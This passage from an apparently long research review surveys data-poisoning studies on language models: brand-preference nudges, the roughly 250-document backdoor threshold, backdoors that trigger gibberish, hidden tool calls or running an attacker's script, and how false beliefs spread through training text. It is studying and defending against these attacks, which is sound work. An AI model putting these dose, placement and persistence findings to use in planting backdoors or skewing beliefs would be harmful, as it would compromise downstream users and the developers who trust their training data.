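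Topic share plausibly explains the flattening. If *x* is the amount of text added and *m* is the weight of the text already in the corpus on the same comparison, a shift proportional to topic share is *M* × *x* / (*x* + *m*), where *M* is the largest possible shift. Once *x* is much larger than *m*, adding more text has little effect. A curve of this form through the 1.3B model's results at the smallest and largest doses predicts 17.9 points at the middle dose, compared with a measured 18.7. The same method is accurate to within two points for the other models except the smallest, where it is off by about three.

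With three doses per model, this is only suggestive. Topic share also can't explain why the larger models shifted with less text, if they were all trained on the same corpus. But if the curve is roughly right, these doses were large enough to outweigh the other text about Citroen and Renault in the corpus. Contributions from scattered individuals would mostly fall below 0.001 percent, on the steep part of the curve, which the experiment didn't test.

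Even 0.001 percent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would be 59 million tokens about one comparison, or roughly a million comments of 60 tokens each. If one comment in 25 gets through, people would have to post about 25 million. Car enthusiasts are unlikely to post that many comments praising Citroen's suspension. Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could reach known thresholds for poisoning. They cite a finding that as few as 250 documents can implant a backdoor, but a backdoor's trigger has no competing text to overcome.

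A broad attitude, such as distrust of large companies, could plausibly appear in millions of comments without anybody organising them. But the corpus would also contain far more text expressing other views on a subject that large. The experiment included no such competing text, because every added passage favoured the same name.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. In the 1.3B model, the shifts fell to 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. They no longer rose steadily with the dose, and some of what remained could be chance, since each average covers only three pairs of names. Tuning also removed a larger share of the shift in the larger models. At the largest dose, about 40 percent of the shift remained in the 65M model and about 14 percent in the 1.3B model.

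These figures come from passages formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which isn't how most people write blog comments. Graf and colleagues repeated the largest dose without the speaker labels. The 1.3B base model shifted almost as much as before, by 18.2 points, but after tuning it ended up 0.3 points below the model that had seen none of the passages. So they found no lasting effect in their largest model from text that looks more like an ordinary comment.

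The effect may not disappear in the much larger models that people use. Zhang and colleagues found that, at a share of 0.1 percent, brand preferences persisted through two kinds of post-training in models of up to seven billion parameters. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes a backdoor that survived later training and affected larger models more. Graf and colleagues used only one tuning recipe, but anyone who downloads an open base model can tune it differently or not at all, and the preference was still fully present in the base models.

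Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, for good ethical reasons. They used simulated sites and saved pages to test whether comments would reach a training corpus. For the training runs, they chose the doses themselves rather than deriving them from the inclusion estimate. Nobody has yet traced real comments through a developer's curation and measured a change in the resulting model.

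The experiment also provides little evidence about values. A model that rates Citroen above Renault has acquired one narrow preference, and the researchers tested for that preference with questions about the same two brands. Testing whether comments can shift a value would require passages that express the same attitude while discussing many different subjects, and questions about subjects that none of the passages mention.

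## Whether a larger corpus dilutes a small contribution

Until recently, studies of pretraining poisoning mostly measured doses as fractions of the training text, as the brand experiments did. If influence depends on that fraction, a larger corpus protects a model. Someone who wrote a thousandth of a small corpus would need to write a thousand times as much to have the same effect through a corpus a thousand times larger. For backdoors, experiments since 2025 have mostly contradicted this assumption, but the answer is probably different for beliefs.

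### Measuring influence by share

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus in their main experiments. The same share of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would be 5.9 billion tokens. They tried smaller shares only with their most effective attack, a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. It still clearly worked at 0.001 percent. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, so reducing the share also reduced the amount of poisoned text. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the share or the amount mattered.

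Other early experiments varied the size of the model. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2 percent of which were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite pattern.

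One of the three tests by Bowen and colleagues concerned an attitude and used no trigger. They mixed hostile answers about Joe Biden, in the style of a Fox News personality, into excerpts from books. The test was meant to represent a company that wants a balanced model but accidentally collects news that leans one way, with no attacker involved. After five passes through the data, larger models picked up significantly more of the hostility. However, every set contained 5,000 examples, so the share and number of hostile examples again rose together, and the smallest share was still 0.5 percent. Excerpts from books also contain few competing opinions about Biden.

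Developers usually train larger models on more text, so each example makes up a smaller share of the corpus. But larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which would counteract this dilution.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, increased model size and corpus size together. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

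The test compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of ordinary passages with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The effect did not weaken even though the share fell more than twentyfold. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

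Model size and corpus size rose together, so the larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples might have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The effect was similar across that fourfold range, which suggests that dilution was weak. The range isn't very wide, though, and many developers train on much more text.

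The earlier gibberish results fit this pattern. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001 percent is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. The next lower share tested, 0.0001 percent, is about 60 documents. The backdoor of Zhang and colleagues therefore began to work clearly between the equivalent of 60 and 600 documents, and the newer threshold, between 100 and 250, falls within that range.

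This threshold makes backdoors a clear example of contributions that work only in combination. If three people each planted 100 documents with the same trigger, each set would probably fail alone, but the combined 300 would probably succeed. However, they would be very unlikely to choose the same nonsense trigger by accident.

### Changing the mixture and the order

Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German, on Pythia 6.9B. The model's intermediate versions are public, so they could resume its training from the halfway point. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1 and 5 percent, and the backdoor's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, almost regardless of the share.

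In one exception, the model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into each batch, the group of texts a model processes before adjusting its parameters. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments. If so, documents have more effect when they are scattered through a corpus, as most nudges are, than when the same number appear in a burst.

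The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made little difference either. Versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from almost the end all learned the backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poisoned text.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German backdoor well enough to switch languages more than 80 percent of the time after somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers summarised these results with a fitted formula, where *n* is the size of the set and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

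success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

Under the fitted formula, a larger dataset dilutes poisoned examples only weakly. Growing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success by about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact form doesn't mean much.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. A hundredfold increase in harmless examples barely affected the number of poisoned examples required. But for every poisoned example, the set also included one harmful request that the model should refuse. The poisoned examples' topic share, meaning their share of the examples about harmful requests, therefore stayed at 50 percent while their corpus share fell. The experiment is good evidence that unrelated text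 does very little to dilute a small contribution, but it can't show what happens when the amount of text on the same subject grows.

The order of the poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the fine-tuning data. Poisoning worked most reliably when the examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came first, the clean examples that followed eventually removed almost all of the effect. When they came last, the result depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the parameters. Placing 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked well with a constant rate, but not with one that declined towards zero, which developers often use.

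Further training also weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the German backdoor faded over thousands of steps of clean pretraining, and how quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Simulated safety training worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers, which discouraged the behaviour without mentioning the trigger. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. Souly and colleagues did not put their 250-document gibberish models through realistic post-training, so their main result concerns base models, not finished chatbots.

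### Why a rare trigger resists dilution

Nobody else writes about a nonsense trigger, so the topic share of the poisoned documents stays close to 100 percent whether the corpus holds a billion tokens or a trillion. Training on clean pages keeps changing the model's parameters, but the gradients from those pages have little to do with predicting what follows the trigger, so they mostly don't change the association.

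Clean text can even help a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor alone, but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. With only poisoned examples, any feature they share could be the cue for the strange behaviour. Clean examples have the same features except for the trigger, so adding them makes it clear that the trigger is the cue. In the fine-tuning experiments in *SilentCall* (2026), clean data also kept the hidden behaviour from appearing without its trigger.

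A contribution therefore has to appear often enough for the model to learn it, and it has to outweigh other text in the corpus on the same point. The first condition depends mainly on the number of examples, and the second on their share of the text on that topic. A unique trigger automatically meets the second condition because no other text in the corpus contains it.

### Where the constant number breaks down

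The number needed can stay roughly constant for one behaviour and still vary greatly between behaviours. *SilentCall* reports 161 runs that tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls, meaning unauthorised requests to outside software, while varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but 250 was far too few.

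The difference was larger in pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line assistant download and run an attacker's script. They trained models of three sizes, each on a corpus scaled to match, and 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any size. They then tried 50,000 poisoned documents with a rare trigger. After post-training, they counted the prompts on which the assistant produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

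| Parameters | Corpus tokens | Poisoned share | Prompts with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

These success rates should be similar if only the number of documents mattered, and should fall steadily if only their share of the corpus mattered. The rates are neither similar nor steadily falling, but each comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues repeated a run with the largest model at a higher dose, using three random seeds, and the results ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent. Chance could therefore explain much of the pattern, so the table is weak evidence for either view.

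A contribution's share of the training text clearly mattered in a study of how models learn ordinary facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. When the biographies made up a fifth of the text, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy on them started to improve steadily only when their share passed roughly 30 percent.

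Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Training favours whatever most reduces the average error for the capacity it uses. A rare fact reduces that error very little, so a small model does better by using its capacity for common patterns. Larger models have more capacity, and the threshold share falls as they grow. One simple rule about a trigger also needs far less capacity than 320,000 biographies. No real campaign makes up a fifth of a corpus, so these thresholds don't carry over to real campaigns, but the results show that a model can train on something thousands of times and learn almost nothing from it.

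The effect of a text can also fade as training continues, even if no other text contradicts it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, added test questions with their answers to training corpora and measured how much better the models did on those questions than on new ones. When model and corpus grew together, the advantage from four copies of each question rose from about 6 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters to 16 points in one with 1.6 billion. The corpus had grown about thirteenfold, so each question's share of it had fallen by the same factor. This result agrees well with the 250-document study.

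But the advantage shrank when only the corpus grew. With the smallest model, 12 copies gave an advantage of 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text and no detectable advantage at 15 times that amount. Bordt and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Each new batch changes the parameters slightly, and training also routinely shrinks them towards zero, so the effects of earlier updates gradually fade. They found that a model could forget even questions it had seen 144 times. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), however, questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after a similar amount of clean training.

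This matters because developers often train models on far more data than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Bordt and colleagues report that an earlier Olmo model was trained on 17.5 times that amount, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on more than 10 times. The 250-document study tested only up to twice that amount. The claim that the number of documents needed stays constant is therefore well supported when models and corpora grow in step, but less so when a developer trains a model of the same size on much more text.

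### From triggers to beliefs

Beliefs lack this protection from dilution. As *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) points out, false documents that need no trigger can affect any answer on a topic. For the same reason, so can every other page on the topic.

Zhang and colleagues shifted models' preferences between factual claims as well as between products, but they always used the same dose and corpus size, so their belief experiments don't show whether a larger corpus dilutes this kind of influence. Their figure of 0.001 percent applies only to the gibberish backdoor.

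Studies have also measured how many documents it takes to implant a false fact by fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically began to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested 40 false facts on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model believed them 8 percent of the time with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and 32 percent with 500. The two studies used different methods and measures, so their thresholds need not match. These experiments did not vary the amount of ordinary text on the subject. But less plausible facts needed more documents, which suggests that the new documents competed with what the model had already learned.

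*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a design better suited to this question, which measures how belief changes with the fraction of statements about a subject that are false. But the design doesn't vary the size of the surrounding corpus.

The attack by Hu and colleagues is somewhat closer to instilling a belief than the gibberish backdoor is. Their most effective documents were ordinary-looking prose, such as a note about a software fix, that presented the malicious command as the expected response to file paths containing the word "anthropic". When these documents made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, the largest model produced the command at least once on 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with 3.2 percent for documents that showed example conversations. Plain statements can evidently change what a model does. But hardly anyone else writes about which command such a path calls for, so, as with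 the gibberish backdoor, the corpus contained almost no competing text.

Backdoor results can also understate the effect of a small contribution. A backdoor has to create a behaviour that the model would otherwise almost never show, whereas a nudge only has to change the probability of an answer the model already has some chance of giving. If two answers are almost equally likely, a small shift could change which one the model gives more often. Although 100 documents failed to make models produce gibberish, the same number might still change how a model answers a question.

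### A corpus ten times larger

Suppose somebody adds 250 documents to a corpus of 100 million, and the corpus later grows to a billion with no increase in the 250. In one case, the added documents contain a trigger that appears nowhere else in the corpus. In the other, they recommend peat-free compost, which 1,000 ordinary documents in the original corpus also discuss, half of them in favour. As the corpus grows, the number of ordinary documents about peat-free compost rises to 10,000, and half are still in favour.

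| | Original corpus | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Added documents as a share of the corpus | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Their share of documents containing the trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary documents about compost | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share favouring peat-free after the addition | 60% | 51.2% |

In both cases, the 250 documents' share of the corpus falls tenfold. The trigger is unaffected, because no other document contains it. The shift towards peat-free compost falls from 10 percentage points to 1.2, and restoring it to 10 would take 2,500 documents. In general, if a fraction *q* of *m* ordinary documents favour a claim, adding *k* more in favour raises the share in favour by (1 − *q*) × *k* / (*m* + *k*).

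These shares of text don't predict what a model would believe. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that models tend to prefer the correct answer when documents contradict each other. A developer with ten times as much text would probably also train a larger model, and in the comment experiments the larger models shifted more at the smallest dose. That could offset some of the dilution.

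Corpora also don't grow evenly across subjects, and a larger corpus dilutes a small contribution only if it contains more text about the same subject. If the extra 900 million documents are mostly about software and mathematics, ordinary coverage of compost may stay close to 1,000 documents, and the contributed documents would still shift the balance by about 10 points.

The example also assumes that the number of added documents stays fixed, which is reasonable for an attacker or a small campaign with a limited budget. It is much less reasonable for aggregate drift, because the number of contributions from ordinary writers grows with the web. A larger corpus dilutes one person's 250 documents, but it doesn't dilute a preference that the new text shares. If 55 of every 100 people who write about compost favour peat-free, a tenfold larger crawl brings roughly ten times as many posts from each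 side, and the split stays at 55–45.

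## Competing claims about the same fact

How a model responds to conflicting claims in its training text is a separate question from how large the corpus is. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka came close to testing that response by training models on controlled mixtures of true and false statements about the same facts.

### Mixing true and false statements

They took Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained them further on newly collected text, a step called continual pretraining. The text covered 52 items of general knowledge, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. The passages imitated news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic prose. In different runs, 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the passages were false.

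These percentages are topic shares, not corpus shares, because the training text contained only passages about these facts. The number of false passages was also large. A run had about 12,000 steps of four passages each, or roughly 900 passages per fact, so even the 10 percent condition included about 90 false passages per fact.

Churina and colleagues measured a belief by the difference in log-likelihood between the two answers:

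margin = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

Suppose a model gives "cheetah", the true answer, a probability of 60 percent and "tiger" 3 percent. The natural logarithms are −0.51 and −3.51, so the margin is +3.0, or odds of 20 to 1 for "cheetah". If training changes the probabilities to 30 and 20 percent, the margin falls to +0.41. "Cheetah" is still more likely, but it has lost most of its lead. If the probabilities change to 20 and 30 percent, the margin is −0.41 and "tiger" is more likely.

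When an answer has several tokens, the calculation adds up their log-probabilities. This lowers the scores of longer answers, but the effect largely cancels out when researchers compare the same two answers before and after training. The measure also ignores every other possible answer, so the researchers had the models write answers too, and sorted these into correct, false and ambiguous (matching neither version).

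| False passages | Written answers that were false, across model sizes | Average final margin, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

The margins in the table use only the first token of each answer. An average margin can be negative while most answers are still right, because a few facts that have flipped strongly can outweigh many that haven't. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent false, but the detailed results show this only from 90 percent.)

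Roughly 25 to 35 percent of the written answers were ambiguous at every ratio. Among the rest, about 11 percent of the 3B model's answers were false when 10 percent of the passages were false. When half the passages were false, between 36 and 51 percent of the answers were false, depending on the model. Over that range, the share of false answers roughly matched the share of false passages.

Churina and colleagues conclude that false text replaced the models' beliefs rather than just making them less certain, because the share of ambiguous answers hardly changed. But that share is a poor measure of uncertainty, because a model that gave "cheetah" a probability of 51 percent and "tiger" 49 percent could still write "cheetah" and be counted as correct.

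Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) examined answer probabilities in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They trained models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that contradicted the first on one detail, such as their university. When GPT-2 XL answered a question about a person with conflicting biographies, its confidence rose through most of its 48 layers, then fell from about layer 40 as the rival answer gained probability. Confidence kept rising in a copy trained without the contradictory biographies. Evenly matched sources can therefore leave a model quite uncertain even when it writes a definite answer.

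### Why answers change suddenly

In the *Layer of Truth* runs, preferences often stayed the same for a long time and then flipped quickly. When all the passages were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 77 passages per fact. These flips happened during training at a fixed ratio. Four ratios are too few to show whether there is also a threshold ratio between 10 and 50 percent.

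The researchers suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a critical level, but part of the explanation may simply be how margins convert to probabilities. If only two answers are possible, a margin of *d* gives the true answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). When the margin falls from +5 to +3, that probability drops only from 99.3 to 95.3 percent. An equal fall from +1 to −1 lowers it from 73 to 27 percent and changes the preferred answer. A steady decline in the margin can therefore look like a plateau followed by a sudden drop in probability. A weak preference, such as for one kind of compost over another, starts with a margin close to zero, so the same decrease has an immediate effect.

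Tian and Rizoiu found a large hidden decline of this kind in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, where they trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 500 statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But in those 15 cases, its average margin for the truth had fallen from 18.4 per token to 0.15, which lowered the odds from about a hundred million to one to about 1.2 to one. Where the model came to prefer the false capital, the margin ended at −0.30. A test that records only right and wrong answers would put the two groups in opposite categories, although their final margins were close.

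The hidden change affected how the model used its knowledge. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about groups of four cities, and a fixed rule uses those answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. On 63 boards, training on false statements changed the choice from the correct capital to the false one. On 26 of these, the model still answered correctly when asked directly. Conversely, with 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital on at least 95.8 percent of direct questions, but the training made them choose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often in the game.

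A strong initial belief protects a model less than one might expect, because training changes a model most when the model gave the text a low probability. Suppose a model gives the truth a probability of 99 percent. In the two-answer case, each false passage pushes the margin down by 99 units, and each true passage pushes it up by 1. If 10 passages in 100 are false, they push the margin down by 990 units while the other 90 push it up by 90, so it falls. It stops falling once the probability matches the 90 percent of passages that are true, leaving the belief weaker but the answer unchanged. If 55 passages in 100 are false, the probability eventually falls to 45 percent and the answer flips.

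In this simplified model, the topic share determines whether a belief changes, while the strength of the old belief affects only how long the change takes. During continual pretraining, the outcome therefore depends on the balance of the new text, unless the developer mixes older text back in. A group that wrote little of the original corpus could still dominate an update.

Churina and colleagues found that answers about concrete, familiar facts shifted more than answers about specialised or time-specific ones. The surprise effect may be one reason, but the wrong answers also differed in quality. One of the questions most often answered wrongly asks what rubber object hockey players hit back and forth. The correct answer was "puck" and the false passages gave "ball", but some of them described street hockey, which people often play with a ball, so the model may partly have learned about a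 different game. The experiment therefore can't show how much being well known protects a fact.

### Which claims have an advantage

How strongly models trained on contradictory text prefer correct answers depends on the kind of errors in the text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had copied the proportions in the text. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the correct solution got 48.8 percent, and the shortfall from 50 percent came mostly from differences in length.

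When most of the solutions followed the consistent false rule, the models usually preferred it. They did so in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did. In a separate experiment, the models shifted somewhat from one false rule toward the truth, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

Errors also have less influence when they are scattered among many wrong answers. If half of all passages give the right answer and the rest are divided evenly among ten wrong ones, each wrong answer appears in only 5 percent of passages, so the right answer easily wins even if the model has no preference for truth. Independent mistakes about compost will mostly weaken one another's influence in this way, unlike mistakes repeated from the same newspaper story.

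Models can also give more weight to some kinds of text than others. Pretraining raises the probability of whatever the corpus contains, so it wouldn't obviously produce this effect. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) uses the example of Britain's prime minister, named as Boris Johnson in text from 2020 and Rishi Sunak in text from late 2022. A model that can't distinguish the sources by date might give the more frequent name or answer inconsistently.

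But writing style contains clues about reliability. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with five biographies of each person in one style and five in another. The model favored details from newspaper-style text over those from social-media-style text 60.7 percent of the time, and details from correctly spelled text over those from poorly spelled text 59.5 percent of the time. A gardener's casual comment may therefore count for only slightly less than the same claim in a news article.

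Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that models favor claims written in a particular style because text in that style usually agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers and added neutral text that mostly supported one newspaper's version. The model then tended to favor that newspaper's claims about other people too, even though no other text supported those claims. A large group of writers who agree with one another could therefore gain influence both from the number of their claims and from the apparent reliability of texts like theirs.

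*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found something similar with random strings in place of newspaper names. In the first stage of training, statements marked with one string agreed with the other training text, while statements marked with another string contradicted it. The models later learned more from new statements marked with the reliable string than from those marked with the unreliable one. The effect was small, and on one test the models learned even more from statements marked with a string they had not seen before, which the researchers could not explain.

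A model can learn claims from a text even when it recognises that the text is artificial. In *Believe It or Not*, a Llama model rated many of the training documents as highly likely to be machine-written, but still changed its beliefs when trained on them. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models shown conflicting claims usually favoured the claim from the more credible source, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this. Those claims were in the prompt, so the result is more relevant to retrieval than to training.

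### Misinformation among ordinary text

The experiments with capitals and cheetahs used far more concentrated text than a real corpus would contain. Alber, Yang and colleagues came closer to realistic proportions in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They added machine-written medical misinformation to The Pile, an open training corpus with a large amount of medical literature. NYU Langone, whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the team, reports that corrupting 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Common medical benchmarks did not detect the affected models.

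Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the team's result that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 false articles about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. The articles made up the same share of the corpus as the smallest dose in the brand experiments, but they must have made up a much larger share of the text about vaccines. The study measured harm in the passages a model wrote, so its result doesn't show how much any single belief changed.

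Real misinformation often contains several claims, and a model may learn only some of them. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu placed 100 passages based on such posts in 256,000 tokens of training text. Of the resulting models' 36 answers about the fires, 15 included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Fewer than half of the 15 answers gave the number 183.

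They then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that used the phrase "arrests for arson" led the models to make false claims about arrests in 58.3 percent of answers when the passages gave the number 24, and in 66.7 percent when the passages gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described criminal charges correctly led to no such claims, although the models often repeated the inflated number. Checking the models only for the false number would therefore have missed many of the false claims about arrests.

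Later training on correct text doesn't always undo the damage. In one of the experiments on capitals, false statements had replaced the true ones. After Tian and Rizoiu trained those models on true statements, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons but won the card game only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4 percent of the time after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected models still won 82.7 percent of the time. This mixture is closer to a web corpus, where false claims rarely replace the true ones altogether.

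### Subjects and languages with little text

If topic share largely determines which claim a model repeats, its answers on thinly covered subjects should be the easiest to change, and there are many such subjects. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how a few subjects dominate web-scale corpora while most knowledge appears infrequently. In small languages, many subjects are thinly covered, and *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) notes that the training text in these languages is also of lower quality. A government that funds most of the news in such a language could supply much of the text on its own policies without thinking about language models.

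This is an inference from topic shares, though, and none of these experiments varied the amount of existing text on a subject or in a language while keeping the added text the same. Training text in a widely used language may also partly protect a model's answers in a smaller one, or spread errors to them. After Churina and colleagues trained models on false statements in English, the models gave fewer correct answers in both English and Russian. In English they increasingly gave the false answer, while in Russian more of their answers were ambiguous.

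A subject can also have so little text that a model learns almost nothing about it, as happened with the invented biographies that Gu and colleagues used. Learning jumped once the biographies passed a certain share of the training data. The jump also appeared in the models' prediction error, which can register gradual improvement, so it wasn't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. A few posts about an obscure village could make up nearly all the text on it, and a small model might still learn nothing from them. A larger model might learn about the village, but a handful of writers could then determine what it learns.

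## How separate influences combine

Most of the experiments so far tried to influence a model on one set of claims at a time. A real corpus reflects thousands of campaigns, habits and fashions at once, and most of the people behind them are unaware of one another. The most precise account of how such groups interact comes from research on algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate changes to the data they supply to a company in order to steer its model. Almost all of this work concerns classifiers, which sort items into a few categories, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

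### One group and its signal

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, started with a single group. Suppose an online garden shop trains a classifier to label compost listings as "recommended" or "not recommended". A group of sellers controls a fraction α of the training listings. They add an unusual phrase, the signal, to all of these listings and label them "recommended". The shop then trains on a mixture of the altered listings, P₁, and the ordinary ones, P₀:

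P = αP₁ + (1 − α)P₀

The group succeeds to the extent that the classifier later recommends any listing with the phrase in it.

How large the group must be depends mainly on how rare the signal is. Let ξ be the fraction of ordinary listings that contain the phrase, and let Δ measure how strongly those listings favour the other label, with 1 as the worst case. If the classifier makes the best possible use of its data, the group's success rate is at least

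1 − ξΔ(1 − α)/α

In the worst case, if one ordinary listing in 10,000 contains the phrase, a group with 0.1 percent of the data is guaranteed at least 90 percent success. If one in 1,000 contains it, the group needs about 1 percent of the data. In both cases the group supplies roughly ten of every eleven listings that contain the phrase, so the guarantee depends more on its share of those listings than on its share of all the data.

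Hardt and colleagues tested how a group can influence a classifier by altering some of its training data. They used nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing site and more than 2,000 training runs of a classifier that predicts people's skills. A group that inserted a rare character every 20 words and changed the skill label controlled the predictions by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10 percent of the résumés in the target category, and even then it did not reliably control the classifier's top choice. Scrambling some of the ordinary labels made the group more successful, as the theory predicts, because it weakened the strongest alternative pattern in the data, which the group has to compete with.

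They also calculated how much of the training data a group must supply to move a model to a chosen setting of its parameters, for simple models whose training error has a single lowest point. If ordinary data push the model away from that setting with strength *G*, and the group's data can push back with strength *H*, the group needs at most a fraction *G*/(*G* + *H*) of the data. For example, if *G* is 1 and *H* is 99, 1 percent is enough. Changes that little ordinary text contradicts should therefore require the least data. A tone or an emphasis may be easier to shift than a fact that appears explicitly on thousands of pages.

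### Allies, opponents and bystanders

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theory to any number of groups. If *m* groups hold fractions α₁ to αₘ of the data, the company trains on

P = (1 − α₁ − … − αₘ)P₀ + α₁P₁ + … + αₘPₘ

Each group's altered data enter in proportion to its size, and ordinary data make up the rest. With unlimited data and a classifier that makes no errors of its own, a group gets its way on a signal whenever this margin is positive:

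margin = the group's own data with the signal − net opposition from other groups − net opposition from ordinary data

All three terms are shares of the whole dataset. Net opposition is the share that pairs the signal with a rival label, minus the share that pairs it with the label the group wants. It is negative for another group that agrees and zero for one that never uses the signal.

Suppose group A's listings make up 0.5 percent of the total and all pair the phrase with "recommended", while ordinary listings count against that pairing by a net 0.05 percent. The table shows the effect of adding a second group whose listings all contain the same phrase.

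| Second group | Calculation | A's margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 − 0.05 | 0.45% |
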